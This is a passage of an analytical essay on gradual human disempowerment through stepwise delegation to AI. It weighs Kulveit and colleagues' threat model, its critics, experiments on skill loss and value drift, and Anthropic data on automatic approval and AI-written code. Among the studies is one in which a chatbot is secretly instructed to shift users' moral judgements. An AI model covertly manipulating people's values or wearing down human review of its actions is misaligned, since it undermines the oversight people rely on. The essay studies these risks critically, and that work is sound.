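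The council held ten votes, and it could have put the larger question to a vote. In his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains without the people affected having such an opportunity. The railway was the only reliable way in and out of the city, since it ran in all weathers and seasons. But many travellers drove, flew or took the bus when conditions were good, and relied on the trains when conditions were bad. The railway could not cover its costs with the fares they paid, so it ended the service.

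Each traveller decided how to make one trip, and she could reverse that decision by taking the train next time. None of them had any reason to think that a single car journey put the railway at risk, but together their choices determined whether the service would continue. The railway company judged demand by ticket sales when deciding whether to keep running trains. Travellers paid only for the journeys they took, so nobody paid for the assurance that a train would run when snow closed the airport.

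Kahn's test was to ask how much each person would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. Suppose that the service needed $250,000 a year, and that 10,000 people would each have pledged $30 but spent only $20. Pledges would have raised $300,000, enough to keep the trains running, but ticket sales raised only $200,000. Kahn's only evidence that people would have pledged more than they spent was his own introspection. His case therefore explains how a town could lose a service it would have paid to keep, but does not establish that this happened in Ithaca.

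The ecologist William Odum later found the same pattern in the loss of coastal marshes. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared through hundreds of decisions about small plots. Nobody had planned this, and Odum thought the public might well have supported preservation if asked.

Delegating decisions to AI could similarly remove a way back, although Kahn was not writing about AI. Suppose thirty councils use AI budget systems in ordinary years, and each plans to hire human consultants if its system fails. This plan is sensible for any one council, but occasional emergencies don't bring in enough work to keep the consultants' firms open. The firms close, and all thirty plans fail together. No council could have discovered this by reviewing its own steps, because its way back depended on what the other twenty-nine were doing.

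### What economies, cultures and states need people for

Kulveit and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state both deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and simply because none of these systems can run without them. They think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate methods, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it.

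People are both the main workers and the main customers in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Most people have money to spend because they work, and their spending gives producers a reason to make what they want.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually replace people in nearly all mental work, which would leave them no other work to move to. Without wages, most people would have little to spend, and businesses would have less reason to serve them. Strikes would also lose their power, because an employer could replace the strikers with AI.

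This could leave people poor, if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call that absolute disempowerment. They also describe relative disempowerment, in which people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less control over what the economy does. Relative disempowerment would be particularly hard to detect by step-by-step evaluation, because living standards could rise every year.

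Culture has depended on people to pass it on. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spread partly because it helped those who used it, and a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This protection was imperfect, and many harmful ideologies have lasted a long time. But if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and hear, an idea could spread without benefiting any human who holds it.

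Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations and journalists wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and the example shows only that behaviour can pass from one AI system to others through what people publish about it.

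States have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards institutions that responded to the population. They contrast this with rentier states, which are funded largely by sources such as oil and can be less attentive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might likewise have less reason to educate people or keep their consent. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry that officers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

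Elections could continue throughout. Politicians might still vote on every law while relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law says.

These mechanisms hardly affect the town council. At step 10 it has lost much of its ability to write a budget, but it still needs residents' votes and taxes. If residents became angry enough, they could elect a council that ended the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which that kind of pressure no longer works.

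Kulveit and colleagues concede much of the objection that these institutions never served people very well. They claim only that economies, cultures and states broadly satisfy what people want, and they mention human trafficking and genocide as evidence of how badly things can go. In their view, the need for human participation limited how bad things could get, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse.

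The history of slavery makes this limit look weak, since slave owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved and still treated them terribly. Many states also support people whose labour they don't need, such as the very old, and Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil. These cases weaken the claim that people are treated well mainly because they are needed. But if people were no longer needed, only votes, courts and customs would be left to protect them, and the record of many rentier states suggests that we can't assume they would.

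### How the three systems affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why a society's power in one area may not protect people in another. For instance, the state may fail to regulate companies, and public opinion may fail to restrain the state.

One system's influence over another can also work against people. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could do the same, and they could buy more influence as their earnings grew.

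Protecting people in one area may also leave them exposed in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government no longer depends on citizens' taxes, and citizens now depend on its payments. Similarly, a state that controls AI-generated media to protect the public gains power over what the public hears.

Finally, all parts of society have reasons to rely more on AI at the same time. Companies want cheaper labour, governments want to keep up with foreign rivals, and individuals want patient and affectionate company, so the overall change can happen without any of them intending it.

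The step from these examples to a loss of influence in all three areas is the least certain part of the argument. Each link is plausible and has some historical precedent, but regulation has also restrained powerful industries, including tobacco. We cannot tell from these precedents which effect would be stronger.

### Whether people would notice and resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would limit it. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas he would expect political movements, conflict and changes of direction.

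Jedlička's main reason is that people respond to what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is taking over could provoke a fierce reaction long before AI takes over anything. Jedlička calls an upheaval caused by the mere expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". He also borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

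The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and cultural resistance, explain why both might backfire, and say that people can still intervene. But they describe the forces that reduce human influence in much more detail than the forces that might restore it. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed. Much of it would have to work through strikes, elections and taxes, which are the means of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to become weaker.

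A simple invented model makes the disagreement clearer. Let $H$ be the share of their original influence that people still have, starting at 1. Each year, delegation removes an amount $p$, and people win some influence back:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t - p + rH_t(1-H_t)$$

The term $1-H_t$ represents how much people have lost, and so how much reason they have to act, while $H_t$ represents how much power they still have to act. The number $r$ measures how strongly they respond.

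If $r$ is 0.2, people can win back at most 0.05 a year, which happens when they have half their influence left. If delegation removes 0.04 a year, their influence falls to about 0.72 and stays there, much as Jedlička would expect. If delegation removes 0.06 a year, people still resist, but they can't win back influence as fast as they lose it, so it falls to nothing.

Even when delegation removes only 0.04 a year, a sudden crisis that pushed influence below about 0.28 would also begin a decline that people could not stop, because they would no longer have enough power to respond. Nobody knows the real values of $p$ and $r$, or whether influence behaves like this at all. But in the model, people have to both notice the loss and respond fast enough, while they still have the means.

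### Policy myopia

Institutions may also fail to respond because something more urgent always comes up. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) uses "policy myopia" to mean the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting hidden structural risks. Sahoo imagines governments that already use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

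Sahoo's argument begins with AI systems that choose which information officials and the public see. If these systems favor information that attracts attention, short and emotional problems will look more urgent than slow and important ones. Institutions then move analysts who should be working on long-term risks from one emergency to the next, and many eventually leave. Deliberation by the people who remain looks slow and expensive next to AI, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. Sahoo calls this loss of ability a capacity cascade.

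The council could lose the ability to budget without the AI system, even though it never decided to give that ability up. Suppose it plans to write a practice budget every year without the system. One year a water main bursts, the next year an underpass floods, and each time the officers have a good reason to postpone the exercise. After six years, nobody on the staff has ever written a budget, and no review of the system would have mentioned it.

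Sahoo adds that an AI system may go on applying the values its designers gave it after people's own values have changed. By then, too few people may have the expertise to challenge it. Unlike the council whose standards shifted to suit the system, the residents may know that they now want more libraries and fewer roads but be unable to get the system to change its priorities.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as registers through which people can contest decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. Sahoo chose the simulation's equations without using measurements of any real government, so these figures are not forecasts. The general claim is also too strong, because governments do maintain some expensive abilities they rarely need, as when they pay for fire brigades in years with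 few fires. Sahoo has identified a real temptation to neglect such abilities, but has not shown that institutions must give in to it.

### Losing control piece by piece

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control that ends more abruptly, with many lesser disruptions weakening a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It attributes the weakness to the way many AI systems become part of society, rather than to any single system. The invented model behaves like this when a crisis pushes influence below 0.28. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the slow decline can be enough without a triggering event.

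It is less obvious how small losses of control add up to a large one. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening, along with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.

Over its chain of steps, the council hands this loop to the system one part at a time. At step 1, the system takes over much of the sensing, because councillors learn what residents want from its summaries. From step 2 to step 7, it takes over more and more of the deciding. From step 8, it also intervenes by moving money. By step 10, the council operates very little of the loop.

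Small losses of control need not add up to a large one, because people can give up control of a task and keep control of the goal it serves. A mayor who can't repair a road still controls the town's roads if she can hire someone who can, check the work, and hire someone else if it is bad. Delegations add up to a larger loss when the goal depends on the delegated tasks and people can't check the work or replace whoever does it. The number of delegations is therefore a poor measure of lost control. A town council might have more control with ten independent systems that it can inspect and replace than with one that it can't.

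People can also lose control without AI gaining it. Suppose the town uses separate systems for its budget, payroll and purchasing, and each reacts to the others' changes. If nobody can then predict whether the roads will get mended, the council has lost control of road repairs, even though none of the three systems has gained it.

### When dependence becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, October 2026) sets a stricter condition than most of these accounts. It counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous. But delegation alone does not establish it, since people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

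Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to show separately that people will hand over important decisions, that this will erode their influence, and that no realistic way of restoring it will remain. Good evidence that people will hand over decisions is not evidence that they will be unable to regain their influence.

At step 10, the council cannot reverse the whole chain with the resources it has, but it is not permanently disempowered. A full return would take 32.5 units, and it has 20. It can still undo the latest seven steps for 17.5 units, which takes it back to step 3, where the system drafts only the lines for parks and libraries. That would restore most of its control over the budget without a full return to the start. The council could also save up, borrow staff from another town, or ask the national government for help.

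Humanity as a whole could not borrow staff from elsewhere. If every country had made the same changes, none would have kept the skills and institutions the others needed. But humanity would have a long time to recover, and people can relearn lost skills from records.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that recovery would fail because people would have no leverage: no labour to withdraw, no taxes to withhold, and no soldiers who might side with them. This is a strong reason to expect recovery to be difficult. They say much less about whether a later government, or AI systems that still followed human instructions, could restore people's influence, and they would have to rule that out to show that recovery would be impossible.

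Whether the change is irreversible also depends on what counts as a realistic means of reversing it. At step 10, the council still has the legal power to end the arrangement, but that power is of little use if no one in the town can produce the next budget. Sahoo's institutions could rebuild their expertise but never find it worth the money. The council from the earlier table, which gives self-government no weight, might have the money and staff to go back but not want to. On a narrow reading, only the council that can't produce a budget lacks the means. But if the others never use theirs, the arrangement will last just as long.

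Experts do not rank this risk highest, at least for the near future. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. The survey covered 24 risks, including loss of human agency, which they defined to include people delegating key decisions to AI systems. The experts did not place it among the five most severe risks or the five they most often named as a top concern, though both lists included power centralisation, which overlaps with it.

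The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and organisations took practical measures against it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They also warn that the estimates for slow risks may be too low, because people may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophe caused by gradual social change.

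The five-year limit makes the ranking less informative about gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years, which they thought might be the only time anyone could still prevent the worst outcomes.

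## Experiments on gradual change, values and skill

The small-steps proposal assumes, among other things, that the council will notice what each step changes, judge every step by roughly the same standards, and keep enough skill to go back. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions separately, mostly on students and over periods of minutes or weeks.

### Whether people notice gradual change

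The best-known experiment is no longer reliable. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to check estimates of the money in jars of pennies, each holding about $10. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. She earned 4% of each estimate she approved, so higher estimates paid more. But the computer checked one approval in ten, and she lost $5 if the estimate was outside the range.

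Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these, and those who had seen the jump approved 24%.

In a second experiment, with 74 people, the rates over the first two rounds at $14 were 43% in the gradual group and 12% in the other group. The participants then estimated the value of some jars themselves. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the other group's $10.23, so the slow rise seemed to have changed what people believed, though their estimates were still well below $14.

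This would be a problem for a council that compares each year only with the last, but approving an estimate doesn't necessarily mean failing to notice that it is wrong. People earned 56 cents for signing a $14 estimate and faced an expected fine of 50 cents, so someone who knew the estimate was inflated could still expect to gain slightly by signing. The second experiment partly addresses this objection, because both groups had the same financial reason to guess high and the gradual group still guessed higher.

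The larger problem is that the result may not be real. Many Co-Authors is a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino record who collected the data. Bazerman reports there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative experiment. It did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. FORRT's catalogue of attempts to repeat findings from the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* lists one failed replication of the paper, which may be the same one.

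Because the replication failed, the 52% and 24% figures shouldn't be cited as evidence that people are bad at noticing slow change, though the failure doesn't show that people are good at it.

Other experiments address a different question, whether small steps change people's own conduct, and their results conflict. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) argues that people gradually disengage from their moral standards as their indiscretions grow. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions. But in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so straight away than when they had first committed minor ones.

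Both findings could be right. A minor offence may make the next one easier, but it also gives the offender another chance to stop. The same applies to the council's ten votes, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect matters more when the steps are legal, public and apparently beneficial.

### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on whether the judge's standards stay fixed. Fifty-three young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, each rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly.

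After rating four of the acts, participants spent five minutes discussing each one with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. After rating the other four, they chatted about harmless topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every act again straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time 14 to 16 days later.

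| | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages did move a little further between the second and third ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction. Teng and colleagues also report different standardised effect sizes for the same comparison in their abstract and results, so the raw ratings are safer to rely on.

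Even the evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than the table suggests. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the directions they would tend to move anyway. Extreme answers are partly chance, so someone who gives an unusually harsh rating one day will usually give a milder one the next time. This tendency, called regression to the mean, hardly shows in the bottom row, where high and low ratings are mixed and their movements cancel out.

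Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the harmless-chat acts that had started above 5. Just after the chat, those ratings had not changed, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued down had fallen. So the immediate effect is well supported. Over the next two weeks, the harmless-chat ratings fell too, and the others held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two groups of ratings narrowed. The lasting effect of the chatbot is

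$$\text{(change in the acts it argued about)} - \text{(change in similar acts it did not)}$$

with both changes measured from the first rating to the last. For the two-week period, their check compares only the second and third ratings, so it is unclear how much of the final drop of two-thirds of a point was still the chatbot's doing.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the harmless one about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it. Across both directions, the chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts had disappeared after two weeks. A councillor could likewise come to disapprove less of an arrangement without changing their vote on it.

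### A chatbot with instructions not to recommend anything

Most councils will not buy a system secretly instructed to change their minds. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They preregistered the study, which means they committed to a plan before collecting the data.

They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas, one after another. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before giving advice on the second dilemma only, 150 of them spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each model. The models were instructed to help people reason, without recommending a decision or promoting any value.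 The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

The main measure was how much importance people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as caring for others and respecting tradition. On a six-point scale, the people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who had read the summary, a small to medium effect of between a third and a half of a standard deviation. The effect came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, and people did not report caring much less about others.

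By the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI and most people finished in about six minutes, the difference had gone. The three groups were between 0.06 points below and 0.08 points above the comparison group. The study could have been too small to detect a slight remaining shift, but most of the effect had clearly faded.

The cause of the shift is also unclear. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the shift may have come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. Rahman and colleagues accept that their design can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the extra time.

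A short-lived shift can still matter if the decision is made while it lasts. Suppose the councillors discuss step 7 with the budget system one evening and vote an hour later. They may have returned to their old priorities by the next morning, but the vote stands. Participants in the experiment also used words and ideas from their own conversations in the advice they wrote, so the conversations affected their work as well as their questionnaire answers.

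### Why one shift seemed to last and the other faded

The two chatbots had opposite instructions, but the experiments also measured different things, so they can't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts and incidental influence doesn't.

Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time. A participant might remember an argument about the manager and his relative, or the number she had given, and answer accordingly two weeks later. She might also become more forgiving of that manager without becoming more tolerant of favouritism in general. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items at every stage, so remembering a particular answer was little help.

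The comparison groups also differed. The Hong Kong study compared people's ratings of acts they had discussed with their ratings of acts they hadn't. In the American study, everyone had at least read about the considerations. The participants, languages and models were different too. So the results don't contradict each other, but they don't show which difference explains the outcome. An experiment could settle this by giving some people the persuasive chatbot and others the neutral one, then testing everyone on both old cases and general values, after ten minutes and again after two weeks.

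Neither study repeated the exposure, which matters more for a chain than how long one conversation's effect lasts. Suppose that each period of use shifts someone's standards by $s$, and that a fraction $\rho$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next period. Just after $n$ periods, the total shift is

$$s\,(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^{n-1})$$

If $s = 0.1$ and none of the shift survives from one period to the next ($\rho = 0$), the total shift never exceeds 0.1, however long the chain. If half survives, the total levels off at about 0.2. If all of it survives, the total reaches 1 after ten periods, which is how the council in the earlier table ended up giving no weight to self-government. The American result suggests that $\rho$ may be close to zero for general values after one neutral conversation. But councillors who read the system's summaries every week don't go a year between exposures,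 and an influence that fades in days could still be present at every vote.

### Whether people can still do the work themselves

Returning budgeting to people also requires people who can write a budget. Several randomised trials have compared the test results of people who learned something with AI help and people who learned it without.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. In four mathematics sessions, students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed to give hints and withhold answers, or only their books and notes. They then took an exam without help. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutoring version by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored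 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the students without AI.

The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. This is a problem for the council because it suggests that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they could manage without the system.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found something similar among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better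 on the quiz than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have done better anyway.

AI help can also improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students had one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a classroom. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. Together with the Turkish result, this suggests that the effect on learning depends largely on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. A budget system that questions the officers' own draft would probably harm their skills less than one that hands them a finished budget, as the council's system does from step 4.

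All three trials tested people soon after they had learned something new, so the results are most relevant to the officer who joins the finance department after step 4 and never writes a budget alone. They are weak evidence about the officer who has written twenty budgets, whose skill may fade slowly or hardly at all. Evidence about experienced people comes mainly from observing them at work.

### An experiment on a whole chain

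None of these experiments followed people through a long series of real delegations in which they judged every step. Such an experiment would be expensive but possible. Teams of five could each manage a small fund of real money, such as a student society's budget or a set of local grants, for ten months. The experimenters would randomly assign each team to one of four groups.

| Group | What the team decides |
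|---|---|
| All at once | In the first month, whether to accept the equivalent of step 10 |
| Step by step | Each month, whether to take the next step, after comparing this month with the last |
| Step by step, with the start in view | The same, after also comparing this month with the first |
| No AI | Nothing about delegation; it writes every budget itself |

Before the first month, every team would write down its priorities and rank twenty sample budgets. It would rank the same budgets again every month to show whether its standards were changing. The group without AI is needed to show how far people's priorities drift over ten months without it. The Hong Kong study shows how misleading a comparison can be without a suitable control.

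The experimenters would also need to know that some steps were bad. From step 6 onwards, they could make the system move a little more money each month away from the team's written priorities. Participants would have to agree beforehand that something like this might happen, and the experimenters would have to reimburse any losses.

The main result would be the share of teams that reached step 10. To detect a difference between 50% and 25%, with the same error rates as in the calculation for the self-torturer, each group would need about 55 teams, for a total of 220 teams and 1,100 people. The number of teams matters more than the number of people because the five members of each team vote together and provide only one decision.

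If the step-by-step teams accepted step 10 more often than the all-at-once teams, that alone would not prove they had drifted. They might have learned that the system did most of the work well. Their records would help to separate the explanations. A team that had not noticed the money moving would have failed to detect a gradual change. A team that had noticed, and now ranked the sample budgets differently, might have changed its standards, provided the teams without AI had not changed theirs as much. A team that had noticed and kept its old ranking might have decided that the convenience outweighed the drawbacks.

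In the final month, the experimenters would switch the system off and ask every team to write a budget without it. They shouldn't ask for many of these budgets earlier, because the practice would preserve the skill they wanted to measure. They would compare each team's time and mistakes with those of the teams that had never used AI, to see whether it could still go back to working without the system.

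## What records of AI use show about stepwise delegation

No one has yet run an experiment on a whole chain of delegation steps, so the closest substitute is records of how people and companies already use AI. These records cover real decisions by far more people than a laboratory study could include. But nobody assigned the users to groups, and most of the records come from Anthropic, which is reporting on its own product and staff.

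### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed conversations that posed hardly any risk to the user's judgement, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated three kinds of distortion in each remaining conversation as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

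| What the AI could distort | What counts as severe | Rated severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

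The severe ratings measure only the effect a conversation could have on someone. The last column counts conversations in which the user showed that the effect had occurred. For actions, 0.018% is about 270 conversations. In some of these, users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and then regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

All these rates are rough. The model's ratings came within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale, one level can separate moderate from severe. The rates also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of use.

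The scale for actions somewhat resembles the council's chain. At the mild end, a user asks whether to send a message now but still decides for herself. At the severe end, a user lets the AI decide most things. The researchers rated each conversation separately and did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so the ratings don't show whether any one person moves through these levels in stages.

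The researchers did look for escalation within conversations, using AI-written summaries of similar cases. When the risk was to people's beliefs, it usually grew, for example as a suspicion turned into an elaborate story of persecution. When people were handing over actions, they usually came back for the next instruction without handing over anything more important, although a substantial number of conversations did escalate. This counts only slightly against the idea that each delegation leads to a bigger one, because a conversation may last just an hour and the council's chain of delegations takes ten years.

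Users' ratings are a poor warning sign. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got more approval than average. Approval was also above average when users had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they regretted what they had done.

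The ratings are consistent with Oberman's assumption that people approve more of an adviser they rely on, but they don't establish it, because we don't know how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer.

Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with at least a moderate risk rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. But different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles. The overall share could also rise without any individual user handing more over to AI than before.

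### What programmers stop approving

Delegation is easier to trace among programmers, because their tools prompt them for permission. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, lets Claude edit files and run commands for the user. Its original default setting required the user to approve each action, but she could switch to automatic approval.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, describes the shift towards automatic approval as gradual and suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users who had completed roughly 750 sessions.

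This is the closest evidence in the records of individuals taking small steps, but the same curve could appear without anyone changing. Suppose that half of all new users approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions and the other half never do, so the average is 20%. If the second half soon stop using the tool, the average among experienced users will be 40%, even though none of them has changed their behaviour. The study also notes that some users may be adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same users from their first session onwards.

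Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it too can track few people over time.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting Claude run and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant Claude much more freedom without intervening much more often.

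Both readings are plausible, and the two rates aren't enough to choose between them, because neither measures how many bad actions users caught. Supervision by interruption also works best when actions can be undone. A programmer who interrupts after a bad edit can usually restore the old file, so checking afterwards may protect her about as well as checking beforehand. But if Claude has sent an email or deleted the only copy of some data, it is too late to interrupt. A user who turns on automatic approval for everything may not have separated out the actions that can't be undone.

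Requiring approval does not guarantee supervision either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and the company suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. The figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Researchers could distinguish careful users from careless ones by inserting a few harmful requests into a test session and counting how many each user refused.

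In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on most of its paid plans. It reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. Users in business teams who had adopted it completed about 25% more pieces of work, although people who chose the faster setting may have been more productive anyway.

Users can still choose a different default, so the step is reversible. But a user who does nothing now delegates more than before, much as the council does at step 7 if it fails to object. The change also makes later records harder to interpret. Since August, an automatically approved session may mean only that the user never opened the settings, whereas before she had to choose automatic approval.

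### A company that delegates its own work

Anthropic has also handed over much of its own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it acknowledges that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and says that this could eventually lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic is not drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, since it sees the big question and has written about it publicly, but describing that outcome does not amount to deciding to pursue it.

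By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. News headlines give different figures, from 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* to over 90% in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. So the company delegated some of this work before the quality was equal, though the gain in speed may have made up for the difference.

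The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much control engineers have given up. Engineers who no longer write code can still control it, but they need to be able to check it. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process makes the remaining parts take up more of the total time.

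Suppose a project needs 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review. If AI does the writing ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 28, and review grows from a fifth of the total to nearly three-quarters. Anyone who wants to save more time will now look at review, so the first delegation makes the second attractive even if nobody wanted both from the start. The same could happen to the council at step 4. Once the system drafts the whole budget in a minute, the line-by-line debate becomes the slowest part, and at step 6 the council gives it up.

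Anthropic has begun to use Claude to review code too. In a retrospective test described by The Decoder, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. Such a reviewer would be useful as an extra check, but if it replaced people, it would miss about two-thirds of such bugs.

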